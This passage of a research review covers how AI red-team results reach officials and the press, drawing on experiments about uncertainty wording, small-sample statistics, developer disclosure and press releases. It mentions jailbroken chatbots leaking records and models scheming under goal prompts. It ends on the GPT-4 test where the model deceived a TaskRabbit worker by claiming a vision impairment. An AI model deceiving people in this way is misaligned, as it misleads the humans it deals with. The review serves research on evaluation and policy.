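*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports the experiment closest to AI policy, which was run in late 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story, others contained expert information, and a control version described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers counted clicks on further resources and recorded who registered for a webinar and who attended.

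In emails to legislators' offices, stories were as effective as expert information at getting the offices to engage. A red-team report could therefore open with an account of what one tester did and what the model replied, probably without losing readers among legislators. The experiment measured clicks on links, so it does not show that stories lead to better decisions. The emails were about AI policy in general and contained no test results.

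DellaVigna and colleagues list one more study about AI, in which Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2022) trained Pakistani deputy ministers in AI and measured their support for using it in policy, with a sample of 301. The study concerns enthusiasm for a technology, and a warning about a flaw might have a very different effect.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned legislators, their staff or civil servants to receive information about AI risks or AI tests. *How new issues become polarized* (Schiff, accepted for publication in September 2025) combines a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states with case studies of AI legislation. A survey can show which party worries more about AI, but not whether a red-team result would change a legislator's mind.

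The experiment in *What policymakers want* (2026) could be adapted to AI red-team results. Policymakers see tables of evidence on two programmes and choose which, if either, to recommend for a pilot or for full implementation. The researchers vary the kind of study, the sample size, the cost and other details to estimate how much each affects the choice. An AI version could vary the number of attempts a jailbreak took, whether the report includes a web-search baseline, who ran the test and whether the developer's rebuttal appears next to the result. It would still measure only hypothetical choices, but it would separate the effects of factors that occur together in real cases.

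### Applying the results to red-teaming

The Brazilian letters were cheap, the mayors could introduce them without anyone's permission, and they were likely to bring in more money for the town. In the American trials, legal and communications staff had dealt with most objections before the first letter went out. Acting on a red-team result is usually harder, because an official may have to delay a product or withdraw a chatbot that thousands of people use to prevent a harm that may never happen. If the official acts and no attack follows, it is hard to tell whether the decision prevented one.

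Companies also dispute findings. AI companies criticised the GAO audit's methods, and some of the criticism was correct. Nobody at the session in Brasília had a commercial interest in persuading the mayors that reminder letters don't work. An official who hears both sides of a dispute may give the finding less weight than the Brazilian officials gave a study that nobody disputed.

For these reasons, a briefing whose finding calls for restricting a product would probably have a smaller effect than the ten points seen in Brazil. The effect could still be larger, because a credible threat of attack can create an urgency that a modest rise in tax payments cannot, and none of the experiments involved a comparable emergency.

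The findings about how officials weigh evidence should carry over better, since they depend less on the specific policy. If anything, officials may find AI results harder to judge. A mayor has some idea of what a 12% rise in tax payments is worth, but few officials know what it means for a model to refuse 94% of dangerous requests instead of 97%. The share of requests getting through has doubled from 3% to 6%, but a report that gives only the refusal rates makes the difference look small.

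Existing routines probably matter for red-team results too, although the evidence for their role comes from letters and is not randomised. Suppose a university team shows a welfare ministry that its chatbot will disclose claimants' records. If the ministry already runs a security test before each software update, its staff can add the new jailbreak to the test that week. If it has no such test, someone must first find a budget, assign the work and decide what counts as a failure. The team would improve its chances by finding out which test, contract or review the ministry already uses before writing the report, and then proposing a specific change to it.

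## Experiments on wording, uncertainty and demonstrations

Most people who hear about a red-team result, including many ministers, have never tested an AI model and read a sentence or two that somebody else wrote. Researchers have studied how ordinary readers understand such sentences, first in climate forecasts and official statistics, and more recently in texts about AI. They usually randomly assigned readers different wordings and compared their survey answers.

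### What readers take "very likely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its probability words numerically. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, and some could also open the panel's table of definitions. The rest saw a numerical range beside each word.

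| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading without numbers in the text | Median reading with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the extreme terms as less extreme than the panel intended. Without numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" was the same as that of "unlikely", and a quarter of readers put "very likely" below 70%. Adding numbers to the text cut the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%. Access to the table helped less. Some sentences contained double negatives, such as a claim that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent, which may partly explain why readers misread "very unlikely".

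A much larger version of the experiment had the same outcome. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes 25 samples in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Of the readers who had only the table, 19% interpreted "very likely" as the panel intended, compared with 37% of those who saw the range in the sentence. For "very unlikely", the share rose from 16% to 32%. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that it rose from 27% to 40% across all four terms.

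About 60% of readers still gave an answer outside the range printed in front of them. Budescu suggested to SciDev.Net that some had let their own opinion of the event's probability influence their answers. Readers of AI test results could do the same, since many already have a view on whether AI is dangerous.

N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no need for a change. He told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and that none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence, because a delegate who misreads "very likely" as 70% has no reason to object. But the experiments tested members of the public, and delegates who work with these reports may well read them more accurately.

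The order of words and numbers can also matter. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which Jenkins and colleagues compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". More people chose outcomes at or beyond the very end of the possible range when the word came first, whereas answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one when the number came first. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* summarises an experiment with 1,202 online participants in which numerical ranges conveyed the meaning of NATO's probability terms better than words alone, whether or not the words appeared beside the ranges.

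A system card that calls serious uplift "very unlikely" could therefore lead a reader to assume a one in three chance when its writers meant one in twenty. If the writers have a number in mind, they should print it in the same sentence. If they don't, the phrase implies that they know more than they do.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Testers sometimes worry that an error range will make their result look weak. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested that worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while a third group read instead that the figure "could be somewhat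 higher or lower".

| Effect on trust, pooled over the four online experiments | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

The figures in the table are in standard deviations, and by convention 0.15 is a small effect and 0.55 a medium one. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range judged the number less certain than those who saw the bare figure, but trusted the number and the statisticians behind it about as much. The word "estimated" alone had no detectable effect.

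Readers with negative attitudes to immigration trusted a migration figure less, but their attitudes did not change how they responded to the uncertainty around it. This is mildly encouraging for AI testers, whose readers also disagree about AI.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, a range did not significantly lower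 trust in either current or predicted death figures.

Kerr and colleagues cite a conflicting study, in which people who saw predicted COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single figure. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants in earlier studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the reverse.

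On balance, testers should state the range. Doing so usually reduces trust only slightly, and by less than a vague admission of uncertainty does. But readers may not recognize from a range how weak the evidence is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers' sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. Officials in Vivalt and Coville's experiments were similarly insensitive to wide intervals. A tester with a very wide range therefore has to state which conclusions the range rules out.

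### Three runs out of ten

In a 2026 UK AISI test, model A completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 runs, and model B completed it in 6 of 10. Suppose a newspaper calls model B "twice as capable".

Model A's observed success rate is 30%, but ten runs leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

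Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 11% to 60% for model A, with *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, and about 31% to 83% for model B. The intervals overlap substantially, but overlap alone is not enough to determine whether the models differ.

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. If the models were equally good, the nine successes in 20 runs would be divided between them by chance, like nine red cards in a shuffled pack of 20 dealt into two hands of ten. A split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37). Scientists conventionally look for 5% or less, so the data do not establish that model B is better.

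The results don't establish that the models are equal either. Model B could be far better, and more runs would help settle the question. If each model had kept its success rate over 30 runs, giving 9 and 18 successes, the *p*-value would be about 0.04.

A baseline can change how results are interpreted. If an older model had failed all ten of its runs, Fisher's test would give *p* ≈ 0.01 for model B against the older model, which is decent evidence of progress, but *p* ≈ 0.21 for model A. Even so, model A's three completed attacks prove that it can sometimes do the whole task, and that may be the test's most important finding.

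A poor headline would be "New AI twice as capable at hacking, government test finds". It treats a success rate on one task as a measure of hacking ability in general, and it treats a difference that could easily be luck as a fact. An accurate headline would be "Two AI models complete simulated cyberattack, but test is too small to rank them". A note to a minister has room for the baseline and the conditions:

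> On a simulated company network with no active defenders, and with the models' safeguards switched off, model A completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs (plausible success rate 11% to 60%) and model B in 6 of 10 (31% to 83%). Last year's model failed all 10. Both new models can sometimes complete this attack without human help, but the test does not show which is better or whether either would succeed against a defended network.

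The interval and the test assume that the runs were independent and took place under the same conditions. They account only for chance variation between runs on this one network. Another network might be much easier or harder, and more runs on this one would not reveal that.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics of AI-risk campaigns argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom in 2024. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, and a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various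 outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The main exception was in the second experiment, where ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

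This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers care less about bias or job losses, but it is weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can rate every risk highly, while a legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose. Extinction risk could displace present harms from the committee's agenda even if its members remained just as concerned about them.

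Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), of the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, argue from their own message tests and other research that extinction warnings have failed to produce sustained public mobilisation. They say that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise public concern more. Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people rate immediate harms as more likely fits this argument, but people who express concern in a survey may not mobilise.

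People can also change their attitudes without changing their decisions. The US cities in DellaVigna and colleagues' study knew their results but still did not use most of the tested messages. Experiments on wording can show whether readers understood and believed a result, but not whether anyone with the power to act would have acted differently.

### Human-like descriptions of models

Red-team reports often describe a model as if it were a person who "lied" or "tried to escape". Critics worry that such language makes readers overestimate what AI can do. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or neutral wording. In the human-like wording,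 nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral wording refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harms, whether humans might lose control of AI and how well safety testing works. Hou and colleagues compared the changes in answers using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When they pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

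A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the change in confidence was about 37, which counts as very strong evidence that answers changed. But the researchers compared this group only with its own earlier answers, and they asked different questions about safety testing the second time, which could explain part of the change. The result on AI's overall effect is firmer because that question stayed the same.

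Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. For a red-team report, this suggests that editors should worry more about a missing baseline than about the verb "think". But the experiment used neutral explanatory articles, and describing a model in human terms may influence readers more in a story about an incident. A reader told that a model "lied to its testers" may infer an intention that the test didn't measure. Repeated exposure could also have effects that don't appear in a single session.

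### Demonstrations

A tester can also let officials watch a model at work or show them a physical object, like the test tubes one biosecurity expert took to the White House. None of the experiments above compared a demonstration with a written account of the same result. The nearest evidence is Schiff and Schiff's email experiment, which tested stories, not demonstrations.

Whatever their emotional effect, demonstrations are weak statistical evidence because the audience usually sees a single run. Suppose the true success rates of models A and B are 30% and 60%. If each model makes one live attempt, a minister watching has a 42% chance of seeing B succeed and A fail, which gives the correct ranking. There is a 46% chance that both get the same result, and a 12% chance that A succeeds and B fails, which reverses the ranking.

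Choosing which run to show makes the problem worse. A presenter who gives model A three attempts beforehand and records any success has a 66% chance of getting a convincing video, even though the model fails most of the time. The video would still prove that the attack is possible. So that viewers don't assume the attack is reliable, the presenter should state how many attempts the model made and how many failed, preferably before playing the video.

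A fair experiment would give two randomly chosen groups of officials the same result, with the same counts and baseline, and let only one group watch the model produce it. The researchers could check months later what each group had done, as Hjort and colleagues did in Brazil.

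## What evaluators and officials report

Interviews and surveys can reveal obstacles that an experiment's designers didn't think to test, because officials and testers describe in their own words what got in the way. But people often don't know why they ignored a report, and some who do know don't want to say.

### What stops officials from using evidence

*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies of what helps or hinders governments in using evidence, most of them about health policy. It counts how many studies reported each factor as a barrier and how many as an aid.

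| Factor | Studies naming it as a barrier | Studies naming it as an aid |
|---|---|---|
| Access to research and its dissemination | 63 | 65 |
| Clarity, relevance and reliability of findings | 54 | 46 |
| Timing and opportunity | 42 | 24 |
| Policymakers' research skills | 26 | 22 |
| Costs | 25 | 11 |
| Collaboration | 8 | 49 |
| Relationship with policymakers | 8 | 39 |

Red-team results can face the same barriers. A ministry can't use a jailbreak report that the developer keeps private, and a report that arrives a week after the ministry has signed the contract is of little use. The high counts for collaboration and relationships fit Caplan's theory, which predicts that officials will make more use of results from testers they already work with.

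A high count doesn't prove that a factor matters, because researchers may have asked about it more often. Of the 145 studies, 109 reported people's perceptions, while only 14 offered documentary proof of how officials used evidence and 11 reported direct observation. Academics wrote nearly all of the studies, and when the subjects included researchers, they often outnumbered the policymakers.

Oliver and colleagues warn that self-reports on this subject may be unreliable, partly because respondents may fear that someone is checking their performance. They also point out that respondents gave similar answers in settings where one would expect different obstacles, such as criminal justice and health policy, or rich and poor countries. This agreement may partly reflect similar research methods.

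In the American cities that DellaVigna and colleagues studied, existing routines best predicted what the cities adopted, yet routines are not among the factors that officials and researchers named most often. People may overlook an obstacle that is part of how their office works.

The 2014 review updated one from 2002, which covered only 24 studies, and the main barriers and aids had hardly changed. Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2018), in *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?*, note that systematic reviews are often long and technical and lack context, so research groups have begun to publish short summaries of them.

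### What developers disclose

Access to research ranked first in both columns of the table, and for AI tests it depends largely on what developers publish. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a study done for the research organisation FAR.AI, compared what six developers had disclosed about safety tests on models from around the time of OpenAI's o1.

| Model | What the developer reported |
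|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | Tests before and after safeguards |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 | Tests on a "low-refusal" version, a term it did not clearly define |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 | Tests after safeguards only |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | A brief assurance |
| Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 | Basic tests after safeguards |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Nothing |

Bowen and colleagues then ran a small demonstration of why officials need both kinds of test. They used harmless chemistry questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they had no access to the models without safeguards. Both o1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% correctly. When they rewrote the questions as requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. An official who saw only the knowledge scores would have considered the two models equally risky. With only the compliance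 rates, the same official would have grouped o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got just 45% of the questions right and so had less to reveal if its safeguards failed.

The FAR.AI position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* describes developers' results as often "too vague to inform policy". For example, Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", but an official cannot tell from this how large a gain would have counted as meaningful.

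Reports also tend to leave out the terms the testers worked under. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers from zero (no information) to two (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the testers evaluated, but only 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. An official therefore often can't tell whether a test was independent, which Cash and colleagues would treat as a problem of legitimacy. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that candidly described a poor test could score well.

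Evidence from 2026 does not settle whether disclosure has improved. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published benchmark results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several had, their scores could differ greatly. On one widely used benchmark, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%.

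These figures describe benchmarks, not red-team exercises, and Bowen and colleagues measured something different, so the two studies can't establish a trend. Anthropic's 2026 accounts of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did describe one underlying model under two levels of safeguards, but Anthropic is only one company. In mid-2026, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, still called for ways to communicate results to different audiences.

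Reuel and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who make or use evaluations, four of them in government. Ten raised or discussed the loss of detail when a report reduces a benchmark to one score. A model might do well on a hacking test overall but badly on the one skill that worries an official. The researchers found their interviewees through their own networks, so the group may share the researchers' concerns more than most officials do.

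### What regulators do with the evidence they receive

US agencies generally must invite and consider public comments on a proposed rule before issuing it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

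About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which had not passed peer review when the comments were submitted. Regulators who want to rely on that research must therefore judge much of it themselves. Thirty-eight organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of the citations commenters made to their own organisation's work.

The study may understate how much evidence businesses supply. Tran and colleagues left out reports attached to a comment, so a company that attached its full red-team results could appear to have offered little. They also measured only what commenters sent, so the study can't establish what officials believed.

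Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former regulators from the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. If AI regulators have similar preferences, they should value detailed red-team reports. But regulators may not act on the comments they value. Tran and colleagues also describe a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, by a researcher named Love. When an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule stayed the same roughly two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to make their rules easier to defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

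This is close to what Weiss called political use, so an official citation, the second level of uptake, is weak evidence that a red-team result influenced anyone. Legislators may also start from different research. Another study that Tran and colleagues cite found that, of the papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two main parties, only 5% were cited by both sides.

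### RAND's advice and its ladder of tests

Kevin Wei's talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (2025) presents practical advice that testers at RAND, an American think tank, have drawn from working with officials. The team starts by asking whether demonstrating a capability would lead policymakers to pay attention and act. For that to happen, officials have to care about the danger and have a way to respond, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention.

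The team then chooses a method from what it calls a ladder of evaluations. Each step up is more realistic and costs more in money, time and expertise. With baking in place of bioweapons, the ladder looks like this:

1. **Multiple-choice test:** the model picks the temperature that kills yeast from four options.
2. **Open-ended question:** the model explains in its own words why a loaf collapsed.
3. **Long-form task:** the model develops a recipe, orders the ingredients and schedules a day's baking with little or no help.
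4. **Human uplift study:** researchers compare home bakers with and without the model, assigning them to the two groups at random.

Testers can combine these methods. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If they reveal a worrying jump in capability, staff spend one to two weeks on closer manual work. Staff save full expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which can take several weeks, for the most serious cases. The weakness is that a quick test may miss a danger, in which case nobody runs the slower ones. UK AISI says it is an open question how well results from one tier predict results from the next.

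Finally, Wei advises testers to connect their number to a model of how harm would happen, a risk threshold and a policy lever, because a policymaker may have a minute to read a one-page summary. Suppose testers find that a welfare ministry's chatbot disclosed claimants' records in 31% of attempts. The minister needs to hear that a stalker who knows a claimant's name could get that person's address (the risk model), that the ministry's data rules permit no such disclosures (the threshold), and that the ministry's contract lets it suspend the service until the supplier fixes the flaw (the lever).

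A fixed threshold also helps officials respond to gradual change. Without one, they may never see a reason to act if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even when the total increase is large.

Wei draws on experience and does not compare reports that followed the advice with reports that ignored it. Earlier studies offer some support for parts of the advice. In those studies, officials judged impact better when given a comparison and adopted changes more readily where a routine already existed.

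### The evals gap

Testers often can't connect a score to a threshold, although the advice assumes they can. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) describes the gap between the tests needed for rigorous safety claims and the tests that exist. Apollo, which designs and runs evaluations, worries that policymakers and companies overestimate how many good ones are available and underestimate how long they take to build.

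After testing OpenAI's o1-preview, Apollo's staff reported that they found it hard to turn noteworthy results into clear conclusions or concrete recommendations, because the field was only beginning to define thresholds, the evidence might not be strong enough to show whether a model had crossed one, and the model might be capable of more than the testers had drawn out. Apollo also says that existing tests only spot-check a risk. A model that fails every task in a small set of hacking tests could still succeed at a kind of hacking that the set leaves out.

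Apollo Research would benefit from the extra funding it calls for, and its account of what others in the field think comes from conversations, not structured interviews. But UK AISI, a government body, had reached a similar view. It considered the science too young for outside testers to certify a system as safe. It also noted that its expert red-teamers usually tested each scenario only once, which means a failed attack is weak evidence that a system is safe.

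Testers also depend on the access developers give them. UK AISI wants enough time before release to test both the version of the model the public will use and one that has not been trained to refuse requests. Members of the public get less access. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. It found that participants could evaluate only systems that companies had already built, and had no say in their design. Findings at that stage are more likely to lead to a patch than to a different product.

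Singh and colleagues also credit these events with teaching people how AI models fail, which the five levels of uptake don't capture. They say that one of the remaining questions about red-teaming is how to use the results. Organisers could partly answer this before an event by naming who will receive the findings and who has to respond.

### Choosing tests for their political effect

Wei concedes that following RAND's advice may mean testing capabilities that are "not the most concerning in isolation". Over time, this could distort officials' picture of the risks. Suppose a team can run only one study a year. It always picks biological weapons, because the government already has export controls and a treaty, and never picks slow manipulation of users, which no agency has a clear power to address. After five years, officials would have five reports on biological weapons and none on manipulation,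 and they might conclude that manipulation is a minor problem even though nobody had tested for it. Casper and colleagues made a similar complaint about evidence that companies select.

The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that researchers in several fields regard benchmarks as deeply political, because benchmarks help shape the world they measure. This would happen, for example, if a government funded safeguards only against the dangers in its reports.

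RAND has a reasonable defence, since a finding may protect no one if nobody can act on it. Its team also tests many models on many benchmarks to give officials an overview, which should reduce the distortion. UK AISI started from a better place by choosing risks mainly for their potential harm, while also considering where government expertise would add most. Testers could do the same and consider political interest only when deciding how to present a result. They should also list the serious risks they did not test, so that officials don't take a lack of results as evidence of safety.

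Media and developer incentives add to the distortion caused by officials' interests. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the press and social media reward frightening findings, and that a headline works almost as well when a model misbehaves in 1% of trials as in 50%. Developers can also benefit from such findings, because a dangerous capability suggests a powerful product. They influence which results get attention through the access they grant and what they put in system cards. UK AISI partly addresses these problems by writing and approving its methods and a draft report, including the kinds of headline claims it expects to make, before testing starts.

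Leicht sees another political weakness in funding. Some funders support both evaluation organisations and the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, which gives opponents an easy line of attack. Opponents can also attack ambiguous results. When a model schemes after testers have told it to pursue a goal above all else, worried readers see proof of danger, while sceptics reply that the instructions caused it. Results would be less ambiguous if evaluators reported how often the model does the same thing under ordinary instructions.

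Leicht's most serious warning is that officials may get used to ignoring results. If model after model is released with alarming findings and no visible harm follows, a later, more urgent finding will be easy to dismiss. He proposes that evaluations lead to a recommendation, from unrestricted release to no release, and make clear whether the concern is the current model or future ones. Apollo's trouble with o1-preview suggests that testers will sometimes have to say they don't know.

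Leicht gives no data for his argument, which he made when o1 was a current model. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows that a government can still react sharply after years of such reports, although officials may have had other reasons for the order. A better test of his warning would compare how the same officials respond to equally serious findings before and after a run of releases that caused no visible harm.

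## How the press has covered AI test results

Journalists usually start from a text that a company or university has already written, although Leicht blames the press for rewarding frightening findings. The best measurements of who adds exaggeration come from health news, where researchers at Cardiff University compared journal articles, press releases and news stories.

### Press releases in health news

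In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. For example, if an article reported only that wine drinkers had more cancer, "wine raises cancer risk" would be an exaggeration.

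| | Advice to readers | Claims about causes | Animal or cell results applied to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases that exaggerated | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| News stories that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| News stories that exaggerated, after other releases | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Exaggerated releases that got coverage | 59% | 57% | 50% |
| Other releases that got coverage | 52% | 50% | 43% |

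Sumner and colleagues express the link between exaggeration in press releases and in news stories as an odds ratio. For claims about causes, the odds that a story exaggerated were 81 to 19 (about 4.3) if the press release did and 18 to 82 (about 0.22) if it didn't. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 20. The ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for animal or cell results.

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases, which journalists read. These figures do not prove that the releases caused it, because an exciting study might lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. Scientists share the responsibility because they approve their universities' releases, as Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*.

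Exaggerated press releases got coverage about seven percentage points more often in each category. Those differences could be due to chance, but exaggeration may still have helped, because the confidence intervals range from a modest loss of coverage to a gain of more than 20 points.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. For some releases, they suggested a headline and main claims that matched the evidence, such as "may raise cancer risk" for a study that had found only a correlation. For others, they suggested a sentence stating whether the study could establish a cause. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could reject any suggestion. The researchers then examined 2,257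 news stories.

| News stories in which | Suggestion made / not made (randomised) | Release had the feature / lacked it (not randomised) |
|---|---|---|
| The headline matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| The main claim matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| A sentence addressed whether the study could establish a cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

The difference for headlines is the only randomised difference that is statistically significant. Effects were hard to detect in the trial because many releases in the control group were already cautious, and press offices accepted only 41% of the suggested headlines and about 60% of the other suggestions. The differences in the last column are much larger, but offices that write careful releases may also differ in other ways, such as dealing with more careful journalists.

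More cautious wording did not detectably reduce coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases were covered whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate wording, though the confidence interval allows for a fall to about 46% or a rise to about 61%. For the sentence about causes, 53% of releases were covered with the suggestion and 56% without it, and the interval allows for a loss of about six points at most. Releases that contained such a sentence were covered more often than those that did not (66% against 52%), but that comparison was not randomised.

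Press offices also seem to have become more careful. Explicit caveats appeared in fewer than 10% of releases about observational studies in 2014 and 2015, but in more than 30% of the drafts offices submitted for the trial. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar change. The Cardiff research may have contributed to the change, but Adams and colleagues acknowledge that participating offices may have been changing their practices anyway.

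For AI tests, the system card or company blog post often serves as the press release, and there may be no peer-reviewed article to check it against. The Cardiff results suggest putting a test's main limitation where journalists will see it first. For example, a university announcing that it had jailbroken a welfare ministry's chatbot could include "in a test on invented records" in the headline. Few journalists will be able to add that detail if the release omits it.

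### Studies of AI coverage

*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares the values that news stories about AI emphasise in different regions. North American stories emphasised caution more, but the difference shrank substantially once the researchers controlled for how negative the coverage was overall. North American news was also more negative in stories that were not mainly about AI. An alarming tone in a North American article is therefore weak evidence that the test results it reports were alarming.

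*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) groups American outlets that cover AI risks by political leaning. Six business outlets (Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider, CNBC, Benzinga and Fox Business) together published about 36% of the American articles in its sample. Business reporters may be more inclined to treat a test result as news about a company and its product, though article counts can't establish that.

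No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have examined how often news stories about AI tests state a baseline, whom they quote, or how many begin with a developer's announcement. Sumner and colleagues' method would work for such a study, with the system card as the starting text. Until then, the best evidence is what happened to individual findings.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and published an account of tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside safety group. In one test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs. The aim was to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Boing Boing (2023) reprinted the steps. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether the client was a robot. When the testers prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not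 reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

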